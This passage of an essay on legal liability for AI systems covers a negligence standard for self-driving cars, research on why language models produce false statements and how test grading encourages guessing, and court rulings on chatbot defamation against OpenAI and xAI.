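Widen and Koopman would hold the machine to a careful driver's duty in each event. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category of "computer driver", so that injured people can sue the manufacturer for the computer driver's negligence. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen) sets the standard as the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. If such a driver would have seen the cyclist and stopped, the manufacturer would be liable.

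Koopman and Widen accept that a system should be safer than people overall, but they don't think a good overall record excuses a particular act. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients is still liable for running a red light. They also imagine a fleet of self-driving vehicles that halves road deaths, but every person it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would call that fleet acceptable, even though it is safer overall.

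Their rule does not penalise a system for being safer than people. Suppose a careful driver would have avoided 90 per cent of the mistakes in the table, whether a person or the system made them. Human drivers or their insurers would pay for 180 mistakes per million junctions, and the manufacturer would pay for 90. The manufacturer would take on a bill that drivers or their insurers used to pay, but the total would be half as large.

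The duty also suits ordinary road accidents because a jury can judge what the car did without seeing the training data. It works less well where no person does the same task. No doctor scores every patient in a hospital every few minutes, so a jury can't compare each output of a sepsis model with what a careful doctor would have done, and the model's error rates are much better evidence. Even on the road, blame is an incomplete measure of safety. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi fleet that brakes oddly and gets hit from behind twice as often as human drivers, without ever being legally at fault, so they want makers to count all crashes, including those that other drivers caused.

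For cars, the two proposals can be combined. A regulator deciding whether to allow or recall a fleet needs the fleet's crash rate, both overall and for subgroups. A court deciding whether to compensate one cyclist can ask what a careful driver would have done. Geistfeld's rule seems least convincing where it would let the answer about the fleet decide the cyclist's claim.

### Why language models are expected to say false things

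*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why some false statements are statistically expected. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to assign a probability to any text. One could use these probabilities to sort statements, calling those above a cut-off true and the rest false. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting. A model will therefore generate falsehoods wherever its probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones.

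Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person's name with a date. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage. More text would help only if it repeated those facts.

A model could still answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They typically give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of about 0.003 points, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Developers who adjust their models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

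Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs three points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*.

The paper therefore only partly excuses developers. Errors about rare facts follow from the statistics of the first training stage, but models guess partly because of how people chose to grade them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the company's summary of the paper compares two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the questions, and answered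 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly. The models differ in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of grading. But they suggest that a developer could avoid most of the false answers while losing few correct ones, which would be useful evidence in a court that considers alternative designs. Under Burton's approach, it wouldn't matter whether the developer could have avoided the errors.

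### Walters v. OpenAI and the value of a warning

In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights organisation had brought. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the organisation's money. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found this out and never published the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

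The court's decision rested partly on warnings. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could produce inaccurate information, and ChatGPT's replies to Riehl had included a statement that it could not open the link he supplied. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and Riehl had not believed it. The court also found that Walters had suffered no recoverable damages.

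Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would make such mistakes. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, since OpenAI would have to pay damages no matter how much care it had taken. The court also pointed to the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users. This reasoning comes closer to judging OpenAI's overall conduct than the single output, although the output was plainly false.

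The ruling is a narrow precedent. It comes from a trial court, it applies defamation law and not product liability law, and the only reader wasn't misled. A person who lost a job because an employer believed a similar answer would have a much stronger case that the answer caused damage, and probably that readers take such answers as fact.

A later German ruling reached the opposite result. In September 2025 the Regional Court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely posted on the social network X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the statement as the company's own. German law does not require proof of carelessness for an injunction of this kind, so the court could judge the single output without asking how often Grok errs. But an injunction only forbids repeating a statement, which is a much smaller burden than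 compensating people for every error.

*Walters* also gives only limited support to the idea that a general warning excuses an expected error. A warning to Riehl could protect Walters, because a reader who has been warned is less likely to believe an accusation or repeat it. But a warning in a car's manual protects a cyclist, who has neither read it nor accepted the risk, only if the driver acts on it in time.
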